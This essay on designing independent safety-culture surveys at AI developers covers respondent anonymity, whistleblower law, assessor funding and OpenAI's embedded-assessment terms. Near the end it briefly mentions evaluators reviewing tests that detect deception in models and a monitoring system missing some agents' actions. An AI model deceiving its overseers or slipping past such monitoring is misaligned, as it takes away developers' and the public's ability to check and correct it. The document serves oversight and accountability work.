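Oxford Economics selected its respondents at random, which is much better than the union's method of sharing a link. People who are angry about a suspension are more likely to follow a union's link than people who are content. But Oxford Economics asked mainly about what attracts people to the work and what they get from it, and it couldn't publish the report without Scale's written permission. It found that 64% thought the work offered good opportunities for progression. That may be accurate, but it doesn't show what happens to an annotator who reports a dangerous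 answer. A better survey would combine random selection with questions more like the union's.

Confidentiality agreements could keep people from answering at all. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Data Workers’ Inquiry* describes a woman whose agreement barred her from explaining her job even to her psychotherapist, so she said she worked for a call centre. Someone who has signed such an agreement won't assume she may answer a stranger's questionnaire. As with former employees, the assessor should get written permission for such workers to answer, here from both the developer and the supplier, since either may have drafted the agreement.

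A contractor may not know which developer she works for. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* describes a project called "Spoofy Doo", which paid people in Egypt $50 to record videos imitating security camera footage for an unknown client. These workers cannot answer a question such as "Does the developer act on safety concerns?" The assessor should get the developer's list of project names and ask about the project instead.

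### What concealment does to a score

Some contractors who think badly of the developer will give favourable answers to protect themselves. Call the truly favourable share *T*, and the share of critical respondents who conceal their view *c*. If everyone else answers honestly, the survey will show

favourable share = *T* + *c* × (1 − *T*)

If 60% of respondents truly hold a favourable view and 40% of the critics conceal theirs by answering favourably, the measured favourable share is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.76, or 76%. A developer could publish that figure without anyone having tampered with the survey.

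The assessor sees only the 76% and has to work backwards, using *T* = (0.76 − *c*) / (1 − *c*):

| Share of critics who conceal | Truly favourable share if the survey shows 76% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 76% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 40% |

Nobody knows which row applies to contractors at an AI developer, so a favourable score can't be interpreted on its own. Comparisons with employees can also mislead. In the fictional developer's employee survey, the weighted result was 63%, 13 points lower than the contractors' result. But if 10% of critical employees and 40% of critical contractors concealed their view, the true figures would be about 59% for employees and 60% for contractors.

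Unfavourable answers are easier to trust than favourable ones, because a contractor who criticises her main source of income has to overcome a reason to stay quiet. Suppose all 1,000 of the fictional developer's contractors answer, and 60% are truly favourable. The survey would then contain 760 favourable answers, 160 of them insincere, and 240 unfavourable answers, all sincere. The assessor can therefore report that at least 24% of contractors are critical, provided nobody had a reason to exaggerate.

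Sometimes people do have a reason to give unfavourable answers they do not believe. An annotator may be in a dispute over unpaid work. A supplier may have just lost the contract to a competitor, or may do most of its business with a rival developer. An evaluator may resent the access another evaluator received. If 30 of the 600 contented contractors gave unfavourable answers for such reasons, the survey would show 270 unfavourable answers, of which 240, or 89%, would be sincere, compared with only 78% of the favourable answers.

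Discarding the answers of every contractor with a grievance would be a mistake, because a person can lose work for having raised a concern. Tamosaitis had a dispute with his employer, but the specific technical issues he raised were real enough that the project was already tracking them. The assessor should ask every contractor, including the contented ones, about disputes and lost contracts in the past year. As with people who have left, the assessor should also check what contractors say about events against their colleagues' accounts.

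### Reducing the pressure on answers

The assessor should invite each contractor directly, using contact details from the suppliers or the task platform. The supplier's managers should only confirm that people may answer. The assessor should also pay people for their time. At the median wage of $15 an hour in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, a 15-minute questionnaire costs an annotator $3.75 in lost pay, and those who most need the money will be the first to skip the questionnaire. The payment should not depend on their answers, and it should come from the assessor so that it doesn't appear on a payslip.

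Every organisation that answers should disclose what it gets from the developer. Income as a share of its total revenue is the obvious figure, but METR would put zero there. The form should also ask about access to unreleased models, free computing power, contracts under negotiation, shared offices and close personal relationships. METR has already disclosed several of these ties voluntarily. The form should cover every tie between the two organisations. Accenture, for example, has agreed to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but it also has a business relationship with a different part of Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools in companies, as NPR reports. The assessor can check the payments against the developer's accounts. Personal relationships are much harder to verify. (What follows when an evaluator acts as the assessor is a question of appointment and pay.)

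Individuals can be asked a simpler question, such as whether the developer's projects provide less than a tenth, between a tenth and half, or more than half of their income. The assessor can report results separately by degree of dependence. If 82% of those who rely on the projects for most of their income give favourable answers, compared with 64% of those who barely need them, the more dependent group may be concealing problems. But people who get more work may also be treated better. Event items can help separate these explanations, because two annotators on the same project should give similar answers about whether they had enough time for the safety checks. If the more dependent annotator reports fewer problems with the same tasks, concealment becomes more likely.

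Contracts can make reprisals harder. In an earlier round of the Future of Life Institute questionnaire, three companies listed whom their whistleblowing policies protect. All three included contractors, and two also included suppliers with access to company systems. Such a policy may not help when the supplier punishes its own worker, or when nobody admits that a suspension is a punishment. The developer should require its suppliers to give written reasons for any suspension or removal from a project, and to let someone outside the supplier review them. An evaluator needs a fixed period of access that the developer can't shorten because of the evaluator's answers.

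Retaliation by not renewing a contract is harder to deal with, because the developer can nearly always find a commercial reason for it. No contract term will prevent it entirely, but the developer could agree to give the assessor a list of every supplier and evaluator whose work or access it reduced in the 12 months after the survey, with reasons. If the list includes one supplier that criticised the developer, that may be a coincidence. If it includes most of those that did and few of the others, the assessor should investigate, and next year's respondents will have noticed too.

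## Protecting the people who answer

Before answering a survey honestly, an employee has to guess whether anyone at the company could find out what she wrote, and what would happen to her if they did. She can't test a promise of protection in advance, so she will probably judge it by what happened to colleagues who spoke up. People at AI developers have had a well-known case to judge by since October 2026.

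### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October, the date given in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security officers asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired to help investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The officers found that some of the three had switched on disappearing messages. A week later, OpenAI called them to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed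 them.

OpenAI said in a statement on 9 October that the three safety researchers it fired had breached its rules on sensitive information in ways that went beyond what they described in an open letter, and that it never dismisses anyone for raising concerns (reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel but that its use was not the only reason for the firings.

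All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without giving details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and within minutes reported the one sensitive message she had opened by accident. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its objection unclear.

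For a survey, what their former colleagues believe matters more than who is right. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made colleagues "afraid to speak". Korbak later said colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise safety concerns and to talk to third parties. Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on. OpenAI also limits assessors' conversations with its staff.

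This is second-hand evidence from people in a dispute with the company. Colleagues who contact someone after a dismissal are likely to be sympathetic to him, and nobody has counted how many others feel the same. The mechanism Korbak and colleagues describe is still plausible. If conduct that was normal last month is now a reason for dismissal, staff can't tell what is allowed. Unclear rules worry everyone whose work comes near them, whereas strict but clear rules mainly worry people who want to break them. The researchers themselves say OpenAI was still writing its internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way.

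OpenAI's denial can do little to reassure staff, because a company that did punish critics would issue the same denial. The blogger thezvi argues that OpenAI would have to send signals that require some sacrifice. Staff may also become frightened even if the dismissals were fully justified, since they can't see the evidence either. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, make this point about a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, they write, and colleagues draw their own conclusions.

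Employees may keep quiet because they are afraid or because they think speaking up is pointless. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter of 29 October from twenty House Democrats. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. An employee who heard about that exchange might decide that raising a concern would achieve nothing. Anonymity wouldn't change her mind, so the questionnaire should offer "I was afraid of the consequences" and "I didn't think it would change anything" as separate reasons.

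The case also shows that current staff, like former employees and contractors, need written permission to answer. The permission should name the assessor and the exact channels, including any encrypted app. Otherwise, the developer could later treat the survey's privacy measures as suspicious. The survey should also leave as little as possible on a respondent's phone, so it should send no confirmation message, save no draft and require no app to be installed.

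### Equity and the promise not to criticise

Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 shows how a company can financially penalize criticism. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused risked losing vested equity, which was pay for work they had already done. Kokotajlo refused, risking shares worth about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI).

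OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In May 2024 it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, was removing the clause from its standard exit papers, and was releasing them from existing promises unless those promises were mutual. This was a substantial change, but some former staff may have missed the message or doubted it. A post on the forum LessWrong, which AIWI cites, put the number of people bound at over 500, with only five publicly confirmed as released. The five are a poor guide to how many are free, because most people have no reason to announce their release.

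Dropping the clause doesn't remove all the financial pressure. People who own shares in a private company get money for them only when they can sell, and the company usually has a say in when sales happen and who may take part. The written permission should therefore state that answering the survey can't affect anyone's shares or their right to sell them.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to drop such agreements. Kokotajlo said in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) that several current OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. The signatories also wanted a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, according to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower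 Protections*. This is a demanding standard, because staff would have to be able to check the protection for themselves. OpenAI had recently fallen well short of it. When its board commissioned an inquiry into Sam Altman's dismissal, employees had no way to give the investigators information even confidentially, according to Transformer.

### Where the law stops

Whistleblower laws were written for people who report wrongdoing, and an employee who fills in a questionnaire is usually doing something else.

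| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53; to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company |
| EU whistleblower directive of 2019, which the AI Act extends to breaches of that Act | Employees, former employees, the self-employed, and workers of contractors and suppliers | A breach of EU law; to an internal channel or a public authority, and to the public only under certain conditions |
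| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies | AI security vulnerabilities and violations, including a failure to deal with a specific danger to the public |

The 2024 signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while the risks they feared weren't illegal. The federal bill would help with this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

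SB 53 does not include outside assessors among the people to whom employees can report. It also leaves out most of the workforce. If 200 of the fictional developer's 3,000 employees have jobs that the law's whistleblower rules cover, the other 2,800 and all 1,000 contractors are unprotected by those rules. An older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government or a superior, but it doesn't cover survey answers either. The European directive covers far more people, including an annotator employed by a supplier, though it is doubtful how much it would help an engineer whose job and manager are both in San Francisco. Under any of these laws, the answer "I doubt my manager would delay a launch" is an opinion about a manager, not a report of a breach or danger.

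Anonymity makes legal protection against retaliation harder to use. To win a case, an employee generally has to show that she made a report and that it contributed to her punishment. If nobody can link her to her answers, she can't easily prove either. She is safest if the developer never learns what she wrote, but if it does, for example because a colleague saw her screen, she may have no record to take to court.

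Winning a legal case may not restore a whistleblower's career. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won both of his cases and received about £10,000, but he is still out of work, according to AIWI.

The developer can fill much of the gap by contract. It can promise not to try to identify respondents, not to ask anyone whether or how they answered, and not to punish anyone for an answer, and it can give respondents the right to enforce those promises themselves. Its suppliers should sign the same terms. The European directive also lets a company have an outside body run its internal reporting channel. An assessor could end the questionnaire with a link to such a channel, for people who know of a specific breach and want legal protection for reporting it. The link must open a separate form, so that an identified report is never stored with anonymous answers.

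### Hiding respondents and checking who they are

In an anonymous survey, nobody, including the assessor, can link an answer to a person, whereas in a confidential survey the assessor can make the link but promises not to reveal it. Many survey invitations use the two terms interchangeably.

Confidentiality makes an assessor's work much easier, because the assessor can check that each respondent is a real employee, remind those who haven't answered and weight the results by rank. But a court can override the promise. For example, Boston College researchers recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised them confidentiality until death. In 2011 British authorities, acting through the US government, demanded some of the tapes, and American courts made the college hand over part of what was demanded.

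Something similar could happen to a survey of an AI developer. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's internal culture, so lawyers on either side could clearly use staff answers about that culture. OpenAI has also subpoenaed nonprofit critics, according to AIWI. The best defence is for the assessor never to hold the link, or to delete it on a date announced before the survey opens.

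AIWI's 2026 survey illustrates how hard it is to promise anonymity while keeping out impostors. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers their concerns, the barriers to raising them and what happened when they did. The core part takes five minutes and an optional extension takes another ten. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer, and AIWI stores contact details separately from answers. An ethics board at Coventry University approved the survey, and AIWI says it will publish a report.

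On its survey page, AIWI promises "no IP tracking, no cookies, no metadata collection". Further down, it says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" and odd patterns of navigation to detect respondents who don't work at these companies. The promise may refer only to data that could identify someone, such as a device's address, and the monitoring may cover only how long people take and in what order they open the pages. If so, AIWI is probably not doing anything improper, but the promise is still untrue as worded. Timing can also identify people when combined with other records. Suppose a company's network log shows that one employee was on the survey site from 2:10 to 2:22 p.m., and the survey's own records show one response completed at 2:22. Anyone who had both would know whose response it was. AIWI sensibly tells people to use a personal device and a private network.

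A frightened employee will read the small print, and a contradiction in it may well make her abandon the survey. An assessor should list exactly what the survey software records, why, who can see it and when it will be deleted, and should avoid the word "anonymous" if the list doesn't support it.

AIWI's other checks also have drawbacks. It asks about trivial details that only an insider would know. If such a question fits only one company, anyone who sees the answer can identify the respondent's employer, even if she skipped the question about where she works. AIWI also removes responses whose contradictions suggest bad faith, but an honest, nervous person may deliberately blur her job title or start date, and her answers could look like an impostor's. Neither check reliably stops one employee from answering several times.

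AIWI has to rely on such methods because it works without the developers' help and has no staff list. Sending a code to each person's work email would prove that they work there, but would also leave a record on the employer's server. An assessor with the developer's cooperation has better options.

### Single-use tokens from a separate party

A token here is a long random code that opens the questionnaire once. The assessor never needs to know who holds which token, provided that someone else hands them out. At the fictional developer it could work like this:

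1. The developer gives the list of 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors to an issuer, such as a university or a law firm that has no other part in the survey.
2. The issuer creates 4,000 tokens and sends one to each person's private address.
3. The issuer gives the assessor the 4,000 valid tokens without any names.
4. Each respondent enters her token, and the assessor's software accepts it once and then cancels it.
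5. The assessor sends the cancelled tokens back to the issuer, which reminds everyone else.
6. After the last reminder, the issuer destroys its record of who received which token.

The issuer knows who received tokens but never sees the answers, which go to the assessor without names. An impostor would need somebody else's token to take the survey, and nobody can answer twice. The issuer can also prepare separate batches of tokens for managers, other employees and contractors, so the assessor can weight the answers without asking about rank. To follow up with people who haven't replied, the issuer can draw 200 names at random from the people whose tokens are unused and give them to the callers. Those conversations are confidential rather than anonymous, and the callers should say so.

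Until step 6, the issuer and the assessor could still identify everyone by combining their files, whether willingly or under a court order. Respondents also have to trust the issuer to destroy its record. A blind signature, a cryptographic method David Chaum devised in the early 1980s, removes that weakness. He compared it to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The employee writes a random number on a slip and seals it inside. The issuer checks that she is on the list and signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon copies the signature onto the slip. She takes out the slip and submits the signed number with her answers. The assessor can see that the signature is genuine, but the issuer can't tell whose number it is, even if it kept every file, because it never saw the number.

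With blind signatures, the issuer can't tell who has answered, so it can't send reminders only to those who haven't. Most staff would also have to trust software they can't check, although at an AI developer some of their colleagues could check it. Plain tokens are probably good enough for most surveys, but after a leak investigation like the one at OpenAI, blind signatures would be worth the loss of targeted reminders.

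### Why a reporting threshold isn't enough

Published results can also expose respondents. The usual protection is a reporting threshold, the smallest group for which an assessor shows results separately. Suppose the threshold is 10, and all 40 members of a safety department say whether they could delay a launch over a failed test. The assessor reports that 24 of the 40, or 60%, said yes. The developer then asks for the result among the 39 who joined before September, and it is 24, or 62%. Both groups are far above the threshold, but each has 24 yes answers, so the one person who joined later must have said no.

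Rounding to whole percentages doesn't hide her answer. If she had said yes, the second figure would have been 23 of 39, or 59%. Averages can also reveal an individual's answer. If the 40 average 3.70 on a five-point scale and the 39 average 3.77, the totals are about 148 and 147, so the newcomer ticked 1.

The assessor therefore has to apply the threshold to the difference between any two overlapping groups as well as to the groups themselves. In this example the difference is one person, so only one of the two figures can appear. The simplest way to follow this rule is to choose one set of non-overlapping groups before the survey opens and refuse requests for other breakdowns afterwards. An online dashboard with filters for team, office and length of service carries the same risk, because a manager can remove the filters one at a time and compare the results. A running total that updates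 while the survey is open does too, since anyone watching it can see how each new answer changes it.

Leaving a small team out of a table may not protect its members. If a department of 60 consists of teams of 30, 26 and 4, and the assessor publishes results for the department and the two larger teams, readers can work out the small team's results by subtraction. To prevent this, the assessor has to merge the small team with another one or leave out a second figure.

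Even a group above the threshold has no protection when everyone in it gives the same answer. If all 12 members of a red team say that someone cut a test short, their manager knows what each of them said. Reporting "more than 80%" instead of 100% leaves some doubt about each person's answer.

These rules hide some of the most useful results. If 8 of those 12 red-teamers answer, their results won't appear under a threshold of 10, although few people know more about the developer's tests. Lowering the threshold to 5 would show their results but make each of them much easier to identify. It is usually better to combine them with people who do similar work, such as evaluation engineers, and to decide this before seeing any answers.

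Written comments need more care than numerical answers. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents, and used it to compare these with news articles based on leaks and find out who had seen the information. AIWI took the case from press reports and did not check it with the company. A developer could compare survey comments with its internal messages in a similar way. The assessor should therefore keep the original comments to itself and give the developer summaries in different words, without project names, dates or unusual details. Summaries have less force than quotations, but people can write more freely if they know the developer will never see their exact words.

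### Randomised response

Some questions are so sensitive that people may not trust any token or threshold to protect them. For example, a respondent could lose her job for truthfully answering yes to "In the past year, did you tell someone outside the company about a safety problem without permission?" Randomised response, a method the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects her by making each person's answer ambiguous.

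In a common version, each respondent privately rolls a die. On a 1 she has to answer yes, on a 6 she has to answer no, and on anything else she tells the truth. Only she sees the die, so a yes may mean nothing more than that she rolled a 1. The assessor knows the odds and can still work out the rate for the whole group. If *p* is the true share of people who would honestly say yes, then

share answering yes = 1/6 + (4/6) × *p*

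Suppose 600 people take part and 30% answer yes. Then *p* = (0.30 − 1/6) / (4/6) = 0.20. About 100 of the 180 yes answers come from people who rolled a 1, and the other 80 from people who answered truthfully.

Using the die makes the estimate less precise. If 600 people answer a direct question and the true rate is 20%, the standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays by chance, is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 600), or 1.6 percentage points. With the die it is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 600) / (4/6), or 2.8 points. The assessor would need about 1,770 respondents, almost three times as many, to get back to 1.6 points. In a team of 30 the standard error would be more than 12 points, so the method is useful only for large groups.

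The protection isn't complete either. Of the 180 people who answer yes, 100 did talk to an outsider. They are the 80 who were telling the truth and 20 of those who rolled a 1. A manager who saw one person's yes would therefore be right to raise his estimate that the person had talked to an outsider from 20% to about 56%. That is far from proof, but it is enough of an increase that the assessor still has to keep individual answers secret.

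The method also depends on people following the rules. Someone who has never leaked anything may refuse to answer yes just because of a die roll. If a tenth of respondents answered no whatever they rolled, the share of yes answers would fall from 30% to 27%, and the estimate from 20% to 15.5%. Even so, when Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues pooled validation studies in 2005, they found that randomised response was more accurate on average than direct questions. The studies covered topics such as benefit fraud, and nobody seems to have tried the method on staff at an AI developer.

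The die should not be part of the survey software, because respondents would reasonably suspect the software of recording the roll. They can roll a real die or use a personal fact that the developer is unlikely to know. For example, people whose mother was born in January or February answer yes, those whose mother was born in March or April answer no, and everyone else tells the truth. One or two such questions are enough, since each needs a paragraph of instructions and confused respondents add errors. The assessor can also ask a random half of the respondents the question directly. If 8% of that half admit to talking to an outsider and the estimate from the half who used the die is 20%, the difference is a rough measure of how much people are still hiding despite the assessor's promises.

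## Appointing and paying the assessor

Even a survey with good questions and well-protected respondents achieves little if the assessor has a reason to soften the result. An assessor can be independent in some ways and not in others. For example, a nonprofit that takes no money from a developer may still have to limit its interviews to staff the developer picked.

### Six powers

It is more useful to ask who holds each of six powers. The right-hand column of the table gives suggestions for a culture survey.

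| Power | How a developer could use it | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the assessor | Hire a firm known for gentle reports | A regulator or court approves the choice, or qualified assessors draw lots |
| Paying | Make next year's fee depend on this year's report | A fund pays, or the developer pays the whole fee in advance |
| Setting the scope | Leave out contractors, or the team behind a recent incident | The assessor decides and publishes what the developer asked to exclude |
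| Granting access to people | Offer cooperative staff | The assessor works from payroll and access records |
| Ending the contract | Stop the work when early answers look bad | Only for listed reasons, which a third party confirms |
| Approving publication | Cut or delay findings | The assessor decides, and removes only genuine secrets |

A developer that holds any one of these powers can undermine the assessor's independence, even if others hold the rest. Suppose a regulator appoints the assessor and an industry fund pays, but the developer can end the contract with 30 days' notice. If interim results look bad, the developer can stop the survey before there is anything to publish. It may never need to, because an assessor who knows about the clause will have it in mind while writing the report.

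Developers worry that evaluators working inside their buildings could take secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Protecting those secrets is a legitimate interest, so a developer should be able to object to a particular person on security grounds or ask the assessor to remove a trade secret from a report. The contract should name someone outside both organisations, such as a retired judge, to check whether the stated ground is the real one and settle disputes.

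If the chief executive's office hires the assessor, executives are choosing who evaluates their own leadership. A committee of outside directors is a better client, though directors would also rather not read that they missed something.

### Who pays

| Who pays | Dependence that remains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The assessor wants the next contract | Oversight of the Millstone nuclear plant |
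| A pooled industry fund | Large contributors can threaten to leave | Britain's Financial Services Culture Board |
| A regulator | Budgets and political priorities change | Norway's offshore survey |
| Philanthropy | Donors have views and investments, and the developer still controls access | METR |

Direct payment by the developer is the simplest arrangement and the one most likely to distort the result. Suppose an assessor charges the fictional developer $400,000 for a survey and hopes to repeat it in each of the next four years. Then $1.6 million of its future income depends on the client's goodwill. A single five-year contract, with all the fees deposited with a third party at the start, removes most of that pressure. The assessor may still hope to win work from other developers, who will also read the report.

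A pooled fund makes the assessor less dependent on any one developer. If nine developers contributed equally, losing one would cut the fund's income by 11%. But contributions would probably depend on revenue, and if the largest developer paid 40%, its threat to leave would put almost as much pressure on the assessor as a sole client's would. A compulsory levy would solve this problem, but only a government can impose one.

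A regulator can compel a developer to pay for an assessment and cooperate with it. But an election can change the regulator's priorities, and a regulator that has publicly vouched for a company has reason to avoid bad news about it. Some employees who own shares in their company may also hold back if they think the regulator will use their answers against it.

Philanthropic funding lets an assessor refuse the developer's money, but it doesn't secure access to the developer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. He thinks only legal mandates for outside evaluation would change this. That seems right for model testing, where the evaluator needs the developer's unreleased models. A culture assessor is slightly better placed because it could reach former employees and some contractors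 without the developer's help. Without a staff list, though, it couldn't tell how representative they were.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to commission a yearly environmental audit, and chose and paid the auditor themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year test of an alternative at 473 plants, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

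The researchers left 240 plants under the old rules. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, at a flat rate that covered the cost of proper measurement. A separate technical team then did back-checks, repeating a random selection of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particulates, while the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, a pattern that honest measurement would be very unlikely to produce. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the true level was over it. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the worst polluters accounted for most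 of the reduction.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the false reports can't have come only from a few dishonest firms. A developer therefore can't show that its assessor will report truthfully just by pointing to the firm's good reputation.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, since the treated plants got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. An industry that adopted only central payment, probably the easiest of the three to accept, might not see the same improvement.

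Random assignment also needs a long list of qualified assessors. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations in the world, and most of them test models and have no record of surveying staff. If only three were qualified to survey developers' staff, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of drawing last year's assessor again, and all three would know they would soon be back.

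Back-checks are the hardest part to copy because nobody can recheck an engineer's candour the way a technician can retest the same chimney a week later. The nearest equivalent is to give a second analyst the raw answers and the pre-registered scoring rules, bind her to the same promises to respondents, and see whether she gets the same figures. This would catch an assessor who skewed the analysis, but not one who let the developer weaken the questions or choose the respondents.

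### Millstone

At the Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut, the operator paid the overseer but gave up most of its other powers over that role. Employees had complained that managers mistreated people who raised safety concerns. On 24 October 1996, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the operator, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, to draw up a plan for dealing with such concerns and to hire an independent third party to oversee the plan.

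The operator proposed the third party, but the Commission had to approve it, and the team could not include anyone who had been directly involved with Millstone. Little Harbor Consultants got the job. It interviewed employees, watched how managers dealt with complaints and reported to both the Commission and the operator. The Commission also decided when the oversight could end, and it ended in 1999.

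Having the operator pay the overseer probably did less harm here than it would have elsewhere. All three of Millstone's reactors were shut down, and the operator needed the Commission's consent to restart them. Favorable reports would not have helped the operator if the Commission didn't believe the overseer. The order therefore gave the operator a reason to want a credible critic, and few companies have such a reason.

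An AI developer whose models are already on sale has no such reason. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could lead to a similar arrangement, because a court or a settlement could require an overseer, give the state a say in choosing it and let a judge decide when its work is done. The Commission kept the overseer at Millstone in place for over two years, while most of the AI evaluations now under way last weeks or months.

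### Britain's bank-funded survey

After the financial crisis and the scandals that followed it, British banks pooled money to fund a membership body, which began work in 2015 as the Banking Standards Board and later became the Financial Services Culture Board. Each year it surveyed tens of thousands of its members' employees on matters such as honesty, openness and accountability. Because everyone answered the same questions, each bank could compare its results with its peers'.

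The board gave each bank its own results in confidence and published mainly combined figures that didn't identify any firm. Banks could usefully compare themselves with others without public embarrassment, which must have made joining easier. But customers and investors couldn't tell from the published figures whether a particular bank was improving.

The board closed in 2023. Its members may have disliked the findings, or they may have learned the method well enough to run the survey themselves. A body funded by voluntary membership, as the board was, lasts only as long as its members think it is worth the fee. A voluntary fund for AI developers would have far fewer members, so each departure would matter more. It should therefore ask members to commit for several years at a time. It should also ask them to agree at the outset that each company's results will appear under its own name, because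 they are unlikely to agree once they have seen the results.

### The terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments

According to thezvi, Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge. OpenAI published its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They cover Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

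All four will study models and safeguards rather than culture. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) likewise defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that add evidence about critical capabilities and safeguards. The agreements are still the best available guide to the terms a culture assessor would be offered.

Transluce has described its terms in unusual detail. Its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. The table sorts the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* by power. The entry on access to people comes from OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by thezvi.

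| Power | Terms of the Transluce pilot |
|---|---|
| Selecting the assessor | OpenAI must approve each embedded member of staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Paying | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace |
| Setting the scope | Transluce can request more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides |
| Granting access to people | OpenAI provides "researchers who can provide context" |
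| Ending the contract | Not among the published terms |
| Approving publication | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Two other terms are worth copying. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. An assessor of safety culture needs a similar way to go above the executives, because they are among the people it is assessing.

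Of the engagements with a stated length, Apollo Research's is the longest. It places six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. The same rule applies to redactions. The rule is good, but Apollo may find a breach hard to prove, because OpenAI can nearly always describe an embarrassing document as confidential too.

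### Attestation and approved contacts

The most important term for a culture survey is attestation, the developer's formal confirmation of something an assessor has learned from its staff. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Apollo says it can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

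Having OpenAI confirm technical facts is defensible. An engineer who tells Apollo over lunch that a monitoring system misses a tenth of agents' actions may be remembering an older version, so checking the figure with OpenAI protects readers as well as the company.

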